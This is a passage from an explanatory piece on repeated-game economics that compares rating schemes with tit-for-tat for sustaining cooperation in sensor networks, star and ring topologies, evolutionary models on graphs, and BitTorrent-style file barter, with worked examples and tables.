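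Ratings did at least as well as tit-for-tat throughout, and the price of anarchy rose as agents became less patient. Xu and colleagues describe the advantage of ratings as significant. The comparison doesn't provide independent evidence for the theory, because they calculated how much sharing each condition allows if agents follow the rule in force, and did not test whether agents would learn to follow it. Welfare per agent in such a regular network depends only on δ, the number of neighbours and the benefit function, so the number of agents has no effect on it. Xu and colleagues ran further simulations of ratings alone on irregular and growing networks.

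### The gain comes from linking relationships

Ratings have an advantage in this model because they make all of an agent's relationships depend on its behaviour in each. Economists have studied the same idea in firms that compete in several markets at once, where a price cut in one market can provoke retaliation in all of them. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, identified conditions under which this helps firms collude. Those firms don't need a reputation mechanism, since the same two meet in every market and see each other's behaviour. On a network, Carla was not involved when Ana cheated Ben, so her relationship with Ana can depend on the cheating only if she has a way to learn of it.

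Linking doesn't always help. If Ana has only one neighbour, there is nothing to link. If she has d neighbours, and with each one she gains b when the neighbour cooperates and gives up c when she does, regardless of what the others do, tit-for-tat requires δb ≥ c. Ratings require δdb ≥ dc, which is the same condition, because Ana's punishment and the amount she can save by cheating everyone at once are both d times as large.

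Spagnolo (1999), in *On Interdependent Supergames*, found that linking repeated games helps players cooperate if their objectives are submodular in the payoffs from the separate games. Submodularity is the kind of diminishing benefit that makes tit-for-tat weak on a network. In Spagnolo's analysis of firms, contact across markets can make collusion possible in all of them even when it would otherwise be possible in none. Similarly, the sensors, with four neighbours each and δ = 0.6, can sustain the best pattern on every link with ratings but on none with tit-for-tat.

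Ratings can also do better than tit-for-tat when links are unequal, even if benefits don't diminish. Suppose every unit received is worth 2. Ana sends Ben one unit and gets 0.4 back, Ben has the same arrangement with Carla, and Carla has it with Ana. Under tit-for-tat, Ana won't share with Ben however patient she is, because she would give up 1 to receive only 0.8 in benefit. Under ratings, she gives up a total of 1.4 and receives a total benefit of 2.8, so she shares if δ is at least 0.5. Conlon (2005) explains in *Seemingly Unrelated Repeated Games* that the gain Bernheim and Whinston found depends on this kind of asymmetry, which lets firms use spare incentives from one market to support collusion in another.

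Even with equal links and constant benefits, a rating scheme can do better than tit-for-tat if agents don't deal with all their neighbours in every period. Conlon gives an example in which Ana meets either Ben or Carla in each period, with equal probability. Cooperation is worth 20 to her at each meeting, while cheating gives her 180 once and nothing afterwards from anyone who punishes her. If only the victim punishes her, she cooperates if δ is above about 0.94. If both Ben and Carla punish her, the threshold falls to about 0.89, because she loses twice as much but can still cheat only one person at a time. Schmid and colleagues found that reputation could work with far fewer repeat meetings than direct reciprocity, for the similar reason that people in their model played one partner at a time.

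Observation errors are another reason to link relationships. In *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors*, Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2016) studied two players who compete in several markets and receive separate, unreliable signals about each other's actions. They constructed a strategy that, with enough markets, has a higher equilibrium payoff per market than is possible in a single market. The strategy responds to the whole pattern of signals rather than adding up separate responses. Linking can therefore raise payoffs when signals are noisy, even in a setting where it would not if players observed every action correctly.

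### Records that nobody has to report

Xu and colleagues assume that the software is tamper-proof and has no interests. If Ana could reprogram hers, she would make it certify that she had shared even when she hadn't, and ratings would deter nobody. Without such software, her neighbours would have to learn what she did from her victims, who may prefer to keep quiet.

*Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows how serious this problem can be. In its simplest example, Ana, Ben and Carla each have a partnership with the other two. Pairs meet at random times, and the third person sees neither the meeting nor what happens there. Each partner chooses an effort a, which lowers their own payoff by a² and raises the other's by a + a², so partners who make the same effort gain a each. A partner who makes no effort while the other makes effort a gains a + a². Higher effort therefore raises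 both the value of cooperation and the temptation to cheat.

If only victims punish cheating, partners can sustain effort of at most λ/r, where λ is how often a pair meets and r is the rate at which they discount the future. If all three players had to disclose all their past dealings, and anyone who cheated lost both partners forever, they could sustain twice that effort and would gain twice as much at each meeting.

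Suppose instead that people can withhold evidence but can't invent it. Ana cheats Ben, who then meets Carla. If Ben tells Carla, both will shun Ana forever. They will then have only each other, and their partnership alone can sustain only the lower effort. If he says nothing, Carla still expects the higher effort, and he can cheat her while she provides it. So he tells the truth only if the effort she expects is no higher than the two of them could sustain by themselves. Ali and Miller prove that, in groups of any size, permanent ostracism that relies on such voluntary reports yields no more than bilateral punishment.

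They point out that earlier theories often avoided this difficulty by assuming that reputations update automatically. Xu and colleagues' software also updates them automatically, so the advantage it calculates is the most that a reporting system could achieve. A system based on voluntary reports may achieve none of it.

Forgiveness can restore some of the gain. If Ana will eventually be readmitted to the group, Ben can expect to work with her again, so he has more to lose by cheating Carla. Ali and Miller prove that temporary ostracism can do strictly better than permanent ostracism if the players are patient enough or the group is large enough. The rating protocol can already allow forgiveness, since a low-rated agent can recover after one period of compliance.

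Public knowledge of when people meet would also help. If Carla knew that Ben had recently dealt with Ana and that he could prove what happened, his silence would be suspicious. Ali and Miller argue that people would then have to reveal everything and permanent ostracism would work again. In the sensor network, neighbours interact in every period, so the timing could be public knowledge. But knowing when people met isn't enough if they can lie about what happened, because Ana and Ben would both rather report that they had cooperated.

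### Errors and the cost of monitoring

Xu and colleagues allow for the mistakes that honest software can make when they design their ratings, but not in their proof that ratings match tit-for-tat. With two ratings, they recommend demoting a high-rated agent with probability C/(δB) after a bad record and restoring a low-rated agent after any good record. The demotion probability is meant to be just high enough to deter cheating.

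Their formula is slightly too lenient. It accounts for the effect of errors on how many innocent agents lose their ratings, but not on whether agents would rather cheat. Since errors weaken the deterrent, the probability of demotion has to be higher. With δ = 0.8, B = 2, C = 1 and one record in ten wrong, the formula gives a demotion probability of 62.5%, but about 77% is necessary to make agents comply. The correction lowers welfare only slightly, as the share of agents with low ratings rises from 6.5% to 7.9%.

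When agents are impatient, errors can make the rating scheme yield less welfare than tit-for-tat. In the example with four neighbours and δ = 0.4, suppose the software demotes agents for one period after every bad record. As in the model of Zhang and colleagues, an error rate of ε multiplies the left-hand side of the rating condition by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.05, agents can sustain less sharing and 5% of them are serving an undeserved punishment at any time, so average welfare falls from 0.90 to 0.74. At an error rate of about 8%, welfare equals the 0.63 that tit-for-tat yields without errors, and at 10% it is 0.54.

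This comparison favours tit-for-tat. Sensors don't receive every measurement that their neighbours send, so Ana may mistake a lost transmission for a refusal and start a round of retaliation. A fair test would need both error rates. The comparison also leaves out the resources needed to monitor everything that agents send, which ratings require.

Monitoring also takes time. *Designing Rating Systems to Promote Mutual Security for Interconnected Networks* (Xu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2012) includes this problem in a model of internet security. The members are independently run networks that can pay to filter malware from the traffic they send to others. A rating agency combines its own observations with the members' reports. Waiting longer between updates reduces overhead and makes the ratings more accurate, because the agency has more evidence for each decision. But it also delays punishment,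 so impatient members care less about it.

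## How does the shape of the network affect each?

In the comparison so far, every agent had the same number of neighbours. Many real networks have a few hubs with many links and a large number of members with only one or two. Xu and colleagues show why this matters by comparing two networks of four sensors: a ring, where each sensor has two neighbours, and a star, where three sensors are linked only to a central one.

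### A ring and a star

The benefit of receiving x units is again 4x/(1 + x), and the agents' patience, δ, is 1. Total payoffs are then infinite, so the conditions describe the limit for very patient agents, and welfare is the sum of payoffs per period.

As before, welfare is highest when each agent receives one unit in total. The average gain is then 1 per agent, so the optimum is 4 in both networks.

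On the ring, every agent sends half a unit to each neighbour, as in the earlier example of sensors with two neighbours. Both mechanisms can support this exchange at δ = 1.

In a star network with Ana at the centre and Ben, Carla and Dan around her, the highest total requires Ana to send each of them a full unit, while each sends a third of a unit back. She gives up 3 and receives a benefit of 2, so she loses 1 in every period. Patience doesn't help, because she has no future gain to wait for. If she stops sharing, the others have nobody left to share with and the network collapses.

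Ratings solve most of this problem by asking less of Ana and more of the others. If each of the others sends y and Ana sends each of them x, she is willing to take part as long as

4(3y)/(1 + 3y) ≥ 3x.

When the two sides are equal, x = 4y/(1 + 3y), and Ana neither gains nor loses. All the welfare then goes to the other three, who each get 16y/(1 + 7y) − y. That amount is highest at y = 3/7, where x = 3/4 and total welfare is 27/7, or about 3.86. The price of anarchy is about 1.04 (Xu and colleagues give 1.036).

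Tit-for-tat can't support that pattern. Ben's 3/7 of a unit adds only 0.40 to Ana's benefit, because she also hears from Carla and Dan, but sharing with him costs her 0.75. She would therefore cut him off, and the other two for the same reason. For her to keep sharing with each of them, x can be at most what one neighbour adds to her benefit:

x ≤ 4y / [(1 + 3y)(1 + 2y)].

The best pattern that meets this condition has y ≈ 0.36 and x ≈ 0.40, and yields 3.23. This figure follows from Xu and colleagues' condition for a single link, but they do not report it.

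| Star of four | Ana sends each | Each sends Ana | Ana's payoff | Payoff of each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 1.00 | 0.33 | −1.00 | 1.67 | 4.00 |
| Ratings | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 1.29 | 3.86 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 3.23 |

Ana does better under tit-for-tat. Ratings raise the total because the threat of losing all three neighbours makes her cooperate more, but the whole gain goes to the others. A hub that could choose between the mechanisms would therefore have reason to oppose ratings, even though they produce higher total welfare.

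### Larger hubs and growing networks

The same calculation works for a star with d agents around the centre. With ratings, the highest total is 9d/(d + 4) when d is at least 2. The tit-for-tat figures come from solving its condition numerically.

| Agents around the centre | Optimum | Ratings | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.87 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.86 | 3.23 |
| 10 | 11 | 6.43 | 3.76 |
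| 100 | 101 | 8.65 | 3.98 |

In a star network, the maximum possible welfare rises by 1 with each new agent, but total welfare can never exceed 9 under ratings or 4 under tit-for-tat. The centre's benefit stays below 4 however much information it receives, so it will never give more than 4 in total, and it has to divide that among more neighbours as the star grows. In a very large star, ratings produce more than twice as much welfare as tit-for-tat, but both lose nearly all of what is possible.

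Xu and colleagues simulated ratings on star networks of different sizes, with an error variance of 8 and δ between 0.7 and 1. Small stars had no loss, but the loss grew with size and was greater when agents were less patient (lower δ).

They also state a general rule that ratings lose no welfare if no agent has more than d̄ neighbours, where d̄ solves δb(d̄) = d̄. For the four sensors, d̄ is 3. The centre of the star has exactly three neighbours, but the star still loses welfare, so the rule can't be right as stated. In the proof, they assume that sharing as much as possible on every link is optimal whenever it gives agents a net gain. But agents should stop sharing once another unit would reduce their net gain, which for these sensors happens after the first unit. The rule holds when measurements are so noisy that full sharing is optimal. In the star of four, this requires an error variance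 of at least 16. Ana then receives three full units in return for the three she sends.

For ratings, differences between agents in the number of neighbours matter more than the number itself, because when every agent has the same number of neighbours, the δ that ratings need doesn't depend on that number.

Hubs also do less damage when the agents around them have other neighbours. In a scale-free network, the number of links per agent follows a power law, so a few agents have very many links. Xu and colleagues simulated ratings on such networks with power-law parameters from 2 to 8. The price of anarchy was between 1.00 and 1.03 without monitoring errors, and between 1.02 and 1.05 when one record in ten was wrong.

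Adding agents to the network causes larger losses. The software uses the whole pattern of links to calculate how much each agent should share, so nobody has a reason to share with a newcomer until the software recalculates. Recalculating also resets everyone's rating, which cancels pending punishments. If a reset happens with probability ρ in each period, agents behave as though their patience had fallen from δ to (1 − ρ)δ.

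In the simulation of a growing network, 50 agents with δ = 0.4 started out with links between randomly chosen pairs, and a newcomer arrived about once every ten periods:

| Chance of recalculating per period | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of anarchy | 1.35 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.41 |

The best rate was about 0.04, or once every 25 periods. The proof shows that, on a given network, welfare never increases as ρ rises, because the condition for sharing becomes stricter. The formal proposition is wrongly stated as welfare never falling. A scheme that kept old ratings when it recalculated might avoid part of the welfare loss.

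Tit-for-tat players could start sharing with a newcomer immediately, though they would still have to decide how much. Xu and colleagues did not test this. They simulated tit-for-tat only on networks where every player had the same number of neighbours, so their simulations can't show how it compares with ratings on stars, scale-free networks or growing networks.

### How news of a defection travels

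Ben, Carla and Dan have no links to one another, but if Ana cheats any of them, all three learn of it at once through the rating software. Without the software, news travels only along the links, so the shape of the network affects whether people can punish a cheat at all.

Under tit-for-tat, only the victim punishes a defector, which economists call bilateral enforcement. When others join in, they call it community enforcement. The simplest form is a contagion strategy, in which each player cooperates with everyone until somebody defects against them, then defects against everyone. It needs no records or messages, since players learn that something has gone wrong when a neighbour defects against them.

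The threat of community punishment is weaker when defection has to spread further to reach the cheater's other neighbours. Suppose Ana cheats Ben and keeps cooperating with her other neighbour, Carla. If the three form a triangle, Ben defects against Carla in the next period, and Carla defects against Ana in the one after that. In a ring of 20, defection has to spread through everyone else first, so Ana's other neighbour defects against her only after 19 periods. With δ = 0.9, Ana gives that loss a weight of 0.81 in the triangle but only about 0.14 in the ring. Shared neighbours make community enforcement faster, which is one reason it works better in close-knit groups.

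Under contagion, a single mistake also leads to punishment for everyone. In a ring of 100 people who each deal with two neighbours, there are 200 actions per period. If one action in a thousand is a mistake, the first mistake comes after five or six periods on average, and within about 50 more periods nobody is cooperating. The same mistake between tit-for-tat players would damage one relationship out of 100.

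Forgiveness is hard to add to a contagion strategy. As Xu and colleagues point out, people who see only their own neighbours can't tell whether a neighbour is cheating or punishing somebody else, so they can't agree on when to stop punishing. They cite work by Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan and by Ali and Miller as showing that forgiving versions succeed only on very specific networks. A shared rating avoids the confusion between cheating and punishment.

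Lippert and Spagnolo (2004), in *Networks of Relations*, find that when people can choose whether to pass news on, nobody does if punishment is permanent. Once someone has cheated, cooperation will break down throughout the network anyway, so the victim gains nothing by warning others. With forgiving punishments, people may pass the news on, because they can then punish the cheat together and keep cooperating among themselves. The published version, *Networks of relations and Word-of-Mouth Communication*, concludes that contagion strategies are a poor choice because they discourage people from sharing information and so delay punishment.

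Permanent punishment also discouraged honest reporting in Ali and Miller's model, but there victims stayed silent so they could cheat their next partner. In both models, gossip is more useful when members of the network eventually let offenders back in.

Lippert and Spagnolo also explain why closed circles can support cooperation that open chains can't. In the earlier circle of unequal links, Ana, Ben and Carla each lost on one link and gained more on the other, so ratings could sustain cooperation. Without the link between Carla and Ana, Ana has only her losing link with Ben, so she stops sharing with him. Ben then has only his losing link with Carla, so he stops too.

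If every link benefits one side at the other's expense, any network without a circle contains someone who loses from every link they have, and cooperation unravels from there. Lippert and Spagnolo compare this to the unravelling in a repeated game with a known last round. This result gives an economic reason for the importance that sociologists such as James Coleman attach to closure, which means that a person's contacts also have ties to one another.

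Strong pairs can make it harder for larger groups to sustain cooperation. Two people who can cooperate without the group's support may refuse to stop cooperating with each other to punish someone on the group's behalf. Lippert and Spagnolo show that forgiving punishments can also overcome this problem, because the pair then has to suspend its cooperation only temporarily.

### Tit-for-tat between neighbours who copy each other

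The models so far concern whether a pattern of cooperation can last once everyone follows it. Networks also affect whether cooperation can spread, because people may copy only those they are linked to. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct Reciprocity on Graphs*, studied this for tit-for-tat players and defectors in a large population. Everyone has k neighbours and plays the donation game repeatedly with each of them, and δ is the chance that a pair plays another round. Payoffs have only a small influence on who copies whom.

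The results depend on how strategies spread. Under death-birth updating, a random player dies or gives up its strategy, and neighbours with higher payoffs are more likely to fill the gap. Under birth-death updating, players with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and the offspring replaces a random neighbour.

Ohtsuki and Nowak represent the network by adjusting the payoffs of the ordinary game. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* sets out the adjustment for death-birth updating. Working it through for tit-for-tat gives the condition for resisting small numbers of defectors:

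b/c > (k² − δ) / [k + δ(k² − k − 1)].

If k is very large, this condition becomes the familiar δ > c/b. If δ is 0, so that each pair plays only once, it becomes b/c > k, a known condition for cooperation on networks without reciprocity, which works because cooperators form clusters and help one another. The formula therefore combines the effects of reciprocity and clustering, and a small k can make up for a low δ.

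The table gives the lowest b/c at which tit-for-tat can resist defectors and the lowest at which selection favours a single tit-for-tat player among defectors. In a well-mixed population, everyone can interact with everyone else.

| | Well-mixed | Death-birth, 3 neighbours | Death-birth, 10 neighbours | Birth-death, 3 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists defectors, δ = 0.1 | 10 | 2.54 | 5.29 | 14.5 |
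| Resists defectors, δ = 0.5 | 2 | 1.55 | 1.83 | 2.5 |
| Resists defectors, δ = 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Spreads from one player, δ = 0.1 | 28 | 2.67 | 7.21 | 21.25 |
| Spreads from one player, δ = 0.5 | 4 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 3.25 |
| Spreads from one player, δ = 0.9 | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

The network matters a great deal when games are short and hardly at all when they are long. In short games under birth-death updating, it makes tit-for-tat easier to establish but harder to defend. Death-birth updating helps cooperators more because the players competing for a vacant place are often not neighbours, so a cooperator is not always competing with those it has just helped.

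A network can also remove the need for a critical mass. Under death-birth updating with three neighbours and δ = 0.5, tit-for-tat players do better than defectors at any share of the population if b/c is above 1.86. With ten neighbours, b/c has to be above 5.29.

Keeping track of more partners probably leads to more mistakes. Ohtsuki and Nowak let a tit-for-tat player's error rate rise with the number of neighbours, for example to 25% with ten and towards 50% with very many. Even in infinitely long games, the b/c needed for tit-for-tat to spread under death-birth updating was then 1.29 with three neighbours, 2.79 with ten and 23.5 with a hundred. They conclude that direct reciprocity works only if each person interacts meaningfully with only a few others.

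*Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity* (Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues, 2013) also combined a spatial network with strategies that remember one round. In its simulations, cooperation took over even in prisoner's dilemmas with a strong temptation to defect.

All this assumes that people copy successful neighbours, which experiments with people have not confirmed. *Direct Reciprocity and Model-Predictive Strategy Update Explain the Network Reciprocity* (Della Rossa, Dercole and Di Meglio, 2020) replaces copying with planning. From time to time, each agent predicts its payoffs over the next h rounds as a tit-for-tat player and as a defector, and chooses the strategy with the higher predicted payoff.

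Suppose a defector looks four rounds ahead and has four neighbours, one of whom plays tit-for-tat. If she switches to tit-for-tat, she starts by cooperating with everyone. She loses 3c to the three defectors, who give her nothing back. Her tit-for-tat neighbour first copies her earlier defection, and the two then take turns cooperating, which gains her 2(b − c) over the four rounds. She therefore benefits from switching if b/c is above 2.5. With eight neighbours, seven of them defectors, b/c has to be above 4.5. On a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, tit-for-tat then takes over completely, provided that agents look at least three rounds ahead.

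Even then, people cooperate only about half the time, because each new convert and its tit-for-tat neighbours keep alternating between cooperating and defecting. Della Rossa and colleagues fixed this with a more forgiving version, in which a new convert cooperates a second time with neighbours it believes to be reciprocators. Nearly everyone cooperated once this strategy had taken over, and the threshold in the example fell from 2.5 to 2.33.

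In simulations with 1,000 agents, hubs had a small effect in both directions. Tit-for-tat got started more easily on scale-free networks, where many agents have few neighbours, but needed a higher benefit-to-cost ratio to take over completely. A defector at a hub has to cooperate with many neighbours at once to switch, so hubs convert last.

### Reputation on networks

Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks*, placed 400 players on a ring, each linked to between 2 and 400 of the nearest others. Players chose whether to help random neighbours, and copied neighbours with higher payoffs. They could help everyone, nobody or only those in good standing, which depended on one of four rules: image scoring, shunning, simple standing or stern judging. Without a reputation system, almost nobody cooperated on any of the networks.

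In the longest simulations, with b = 15, c = 1 and 1% errors in both actions and judgements, simple standing kept cooperation high at every number of neighbours. Stern judging did too when everyone shared the same opinions. When players judged independently, stern judging produced an intermediate level of cooperation if each player had only two neighbours, and almost none otherwise. Private disagreements cause the same breakdown in populations without a network, and limiting the number of neighbours did little to prevent it.

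Image scoring benefited most from the network. On the ring, groups of discriminators replace defectors, unconditional helpers replace discriminators, and defectors replace the helpers, but these replacements happen in different places at different times, so all three types can survive. With shared opinions, cooperation peaked at around 64 neighbours and fell to zero in the densest networks.

Sasaki and colleagues restricted whom players could help and copy, but everyone learned about every act. Their results therefore show how reputation works when interaction is local and information is global, as on a large trading site with local deliveries. They don't show how it works when people hear only about those nearby.

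In *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Righi and Takács (2018) limited information and let reputation compete directly with tit-for-tat. They simulated 240 agents on a random network in which one in ten possible links existed, so each agent had about 24 neighbours. Two neighbours typically had two or three others in common. Agents played the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs and occasionally copied their most successful neighbour.

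One reputation strategy, connected reciprocity, copies what the partner last did to a randomly chosen mutual neighbour. Another, unconnected reciprocity, copies what the partner last did to any of the partner's neighbours. The other competing strategies were tit-for-tat, stern judging, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection.

Tit-for-tat took over in almost every run and could do so from a small initial share. Stern judging always died out. Making the population larger did not give reputation the advantage. Without tit-for-tat, cooperation was generally lower, and connected reciprocity usually beat unconnected reciprocity. Righi and Takács explain that in a closed group of three, retaliation soon affects everyone, whereas someone with no link to the victim gains nothing from punishing the offender on the victim's behalf.

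When tit-for-tat players sometimes forgot what a partner had done, the ranking changed and connected reciprocity became the dominant strategy. Runs ended either with everyone defecting or with cooperation about half the time. But only tit-for-tat players had imperfect memories, while players who used reputation always recalled or heard correctly what had happened between other people. The result therefore shows that tit-for-tat depends on good memory, but not that reputation would win if both kinds of information were equally unreliable.

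A player can combine tit-for-tat with reputation. Sasaki and colleagues describe a strategy called Observer Tit for Tat, in which a player defects in the first round if a new partner's last action towards someone else was a defection, and then plays ordinary tit-for-tat. Pollock and Dugatkin showed that this can do better than ordinary tit-for-tat when there are many defectors, because the player avoids being exploited at the first meeting. The player only needs to know each new partner's last action, which a single shared neighbour could report.

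## What is lost when the person one helps has nothing to give back?

Tit-for-tat needs two people who can each do something for the other. Suppose three people share computer files. Ana has a film that Ben wants, Ben has an album that Carla wants, and Carla has a novel that Ana wants. If each sends one file, all three get what they want. But Ben has nothing that Ana wants, so he can neither reward her for sending the film nor punish her for withholding it, however often they meet. Xu and colleagues note that direct reciprocity can't be applied when interests are this one-sided. Their rating protocol can keep all three sending files under the same condition as in a two-person swap, δb ≥ c.

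When the person one helps has nothing to give back, the exchange lacks what economists call a double coincidence of wants, in which each side has what the other wants. Aperjis, Johari and Freedman (2011), in *Bilateral and Multilateral Exchanges for Peer-Assisted Content Distribution*, quote the nineteenth-century economist W. S. Jevons, who thought such a coincidence "will rarely happen".

Much of the research on this problem concerns BitTorrent, a system where people download pieces of files from one another. The people downloading the same file form a swarm, and each user's software sends pieces mainly to the users who send it the most, which is a version of tit-for-tat. Two users in a swarm can usually trade because they are missing different pieces. The problem arises between people who want different files.

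### Accepting a file only to trade it

Ana doesn't want Ben's album, but she could take it in return for the film and then swap it for Carla's novel. Both exchanges are now direct swaps, but together they take four uploads instead of three. Ana sends the film to Ben and the album to Carla, Ben sends Ana the album, and Carla sends Ana the novel, so Ana uploads twice as much as either of the others. If they split the files into thirds and take turns as the middleman, each uploads four thirds of a file.

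When k people form a circle in which each wants the next person's file, and they share only by swapping, one file has to travel the long way round. Its owner swaps it for the file they want, the recipient does the same, and so on until it reaches the person who wants it. This takes k − 1 swaps, or 2(k − 1) uploads, whereas giving each file directly to the person who wants it takes k uploads. Ten people need 18 uploads instead of 10.

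The k people in the circle need at least k − 1 direct swaps if they trade whole files. No smaller group within the circle has everything its members want, so the swaps must connect all k people. Menasché (2011), in *Enabling Peer-to-Peer Swarming for Multi-Commodity Dissemination*, reports that splitting the files doesn't lower the total.

The average number of uploads per person, 2 − 2/k, approaches two as the circle grows. Menasché, Laurent Massoulié and Don Towsley showed in 2010 that two is also the upper limit for any pattern in which everyone uploads as much as they download and nobody passes on a file that they didn't have at the start. Direct swaps can deliver the same files without anyone uploading more than twice as much, provided that users accept files they don't want and can divide a file among several partners.

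The proof breaks the pattern into circles and converts them one at a time. If a file has only one owner in a circle, that file can travel the long way round the circle, as the album did. If every file has at least two owners in the circle, users can send half of each file under one assignment of suppliers and half under another, which replaces the circle with shorter ones. Repeating this leaves only circles that are easy to convert. Menasché left open whether the bound also holds when the original pattern already uses middlemen.

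Doubling the uploads does not necessarily halve welfare. With b = 3 and c = 1 per upload, the circle of three produces a welfare of 6 with three uploads and 5 with four, so the price of anarchy is 1.2. In a very long circle, welfare per person falls from b − c to almost b − 2c, which is from 2 to almost 1 with these values. If b is less than 2c, the total cost of a long enough chain of swaps exceeds its total benefit.

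The bound also relies on files being easy to store and copy. Ana can take the album today, pass it on tomorrow and still have a copy for the next person who wants it. If Ben offered an hour of babysitting instead, she couldn't keep it and hand it to Carla later. She could accept a promise that he will babysit for anyone she names, but that would be a form of credit, and Carla would have to trust Ben to honour it. Without such promises, direct exchange between pairs produces nothing in this circle, and the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Ana could store a physical object such as a DVD and pass it on, which is enough for a simple circle, but the general proof requires copying because it counts everyone who receives a file as a new source of it.

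### Finding someone to trade with

Even when trading files, Ana has to know that Carla wants the album. Menasché simulated 200 users and 100 files, in which the most popular files were also the scarcest. Each user had ten files, wanted ten, could store only ten and left after at most 40 rounds. The simulation paired users at random in each round. When users swapped only if both got a file they wanted, they left still missing an average of 4.25 files. When only one of the two had to want the file they got, the average fell to 0.91.

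Menasché then added a public board showing the supply of and demand for each file, and a matchmaker that chose the pairs. Users who insisted on mutually useful swaps now got all ten files in about ten rounds, the fastest possible. The board and matchmaker needed to know only what people had and wanted, not how they had behaved. They were less effective when each user wanted just two files. Some users then had to accept swaps that gave neither side anything it wanted, and total uploads could more than double.

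Mutual wants can be rare, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there are 1,000 equally popular files, and each user has one and wants one. The chance that a given stranger has the file Ana wants and also wants hers is one in a million, so she needs about a million other users to expect one direct partner. She needs only about 32,000 to expect one circle of three, in which each user gives to the next, because there are far more ways to choose two other users than one. If everyone shares ten files but still wants only one, she needs about 10,000 users to expect a direct partner, because a stranger is ten times as likely to have the file she wants and ten times as likely to want one of hers.

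Two people are more likely to each have what the other wants when some files are much more popular than others, because many people have and want the same few files. Aperjis and colleagues proved that if demand is concentrated enough, nearly everyone in a very large system can find a direct partner. They also estimated the popularity of 7,323 files from about 1.4 million BitTorrent downloads and simulated users who drew files at random according to that popularity. When each user shared one file and wanted one, most had no direct partner, although nearly all could trade in a circle of users. When everyone shared at least ten files, over 96% had a direct partner in a system the size of the one in the data, which had about 680,000 users.

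Real users shared far less than that. Only 2% of those in the data had more than ten files and about two thirds had just one, though a few had more than 400. When Aperjis and colleagues used the actual distribution, which averages two files per user, more people lacked a partner than if everyone had exactly two.

### What prices would add

Having a partner doesn't guarantee efficient trades. In the model of Aperjis and colleagues, each pair of users has an exchange ratio, the amount one user downloads from the other per unit uploaded. In a bilateral equilibrium, all users are content with their trades at these ratios. In a multilateral equilibrium, each user's uploads have a price, and users can spend what they earn on downloads from anyone.

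An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Multilateral equilibria always meet this standard. Aperjis and colleagues proved that a bilateral equilibrium meets it exactly when some set of prices would lead people to choose the same trades. (They assume that uploading becomes so costly near a user's maximum capacity that nobody reaches it.)

In a circle of unequal links like the earlier one, Ana, Ben and Carla each upload two units to the next person for every unit that person sends back. No set of prices can support this, because Ben's uploads would have to be priced at twice Ana's, Carla's at twice Ben's, and Ana's at twice Carla's. The three can therefore do better. If Ben sends Ana slightly more, Carla sends Ben the same amount extra, and Ana does the same for Carla, each uploads one extra unit for every extra unit received, instead of two. No pair can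 arrange this alone, because one side would be giving the other more and getting nothing extra back.

These results compare barter with money, not with ratings. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems*, a 2012 study of tokens that serve as money within a system, treats tokens, barter and reputation as separate ways to prevent free riding and gives BitTorrent as the best-known example of barter. A user who downloads spends tokens and eventually has to earn more, but a user with a high rating keeps it by following the recommendations, even if they let her take more than she gives. The gap between bilateral and multilateral equilibria measures the loss from bilateral exchange. A rating scheme might recover less of that loss if ratings are often wrong or too coarse to reflect how much each person contributes.

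### Tit-for-tat around a circle

People can also trade in a circle without money, ratings or unwanted files. Ana sends Ben pieces of the film only while Carla keeps sending her pieces of the novel, and the other two follow the same rule. If Ana stops, Ben stops sending to Carla, who then stops sending to Ana. Once the circle has formed, each person needs to watch only what they receive. This can work even for things that people can't store or copy. Eidenbenz, Locher and colleagues mention organ donation, where economists have designed exchanges among more than two parties, in *Boosting Market Liquidity of Peer-to-Peer Systems Through Cyclic Trading* (2012).

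The drawback, as with contagion strategies on a ring, is that punishment takes longer to reach the offender in a longer circle. If everyone copies what they received in the previous period, a refusal saves Ana c immediately and costs her b after k − 1 periods. She therefore keeps sharing if

δᵏ⁻¹b ≥ c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, sustaining help in a circle requires a δ of at least 0.33 for two people, 0.58 for three and 0.89 for ten. If everyone sees accurate ratings by the next period, 0.33 is enough for a circle of any size.

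Long circles are also hard to organize. In BitTorrent data, Eidenbenz and colleagues found that each additional member multiplied the number of possible circles by 1,000 to 10,000. In their simulations of 365 users and 100 swarms, circles of up to three brought most of the gain in download speed. Longer circles added little speed and required far more communication.

### Credit and intermediaries

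Some people have nothing to give back because they have only just arrived. In *On Cooperative Content Distribution and the Price of Barter*, Ganesan and Seshadri studied how fast a server can distribute a file to computers that can each upload one piece per time step. With full cooperation, it takes 109 steps to get 100 pieces to 1,023 computers. Under strict barter, a computer with no pieces can get its first one only from the server, so distribution takes at least 1,023 steps. The two researchers found that looser forms of barter could in theory match full cooperation. BitTorrent gets newcomers started by having users also send pieces to a few others chosen at random.

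Credit lets people repay help later, but under tit-for-tat this works only if the same two people meet again. *One hop Reputations for Peer to Peer File Sharing Workloads* (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, 2008) tracked more than 14 million BitTorrent users. Over a month, 91.5% of the pairs who shared a swarm did so only once. Yet 97% of users were linked to one another, either directly or through one of the 2,000 most popular users.

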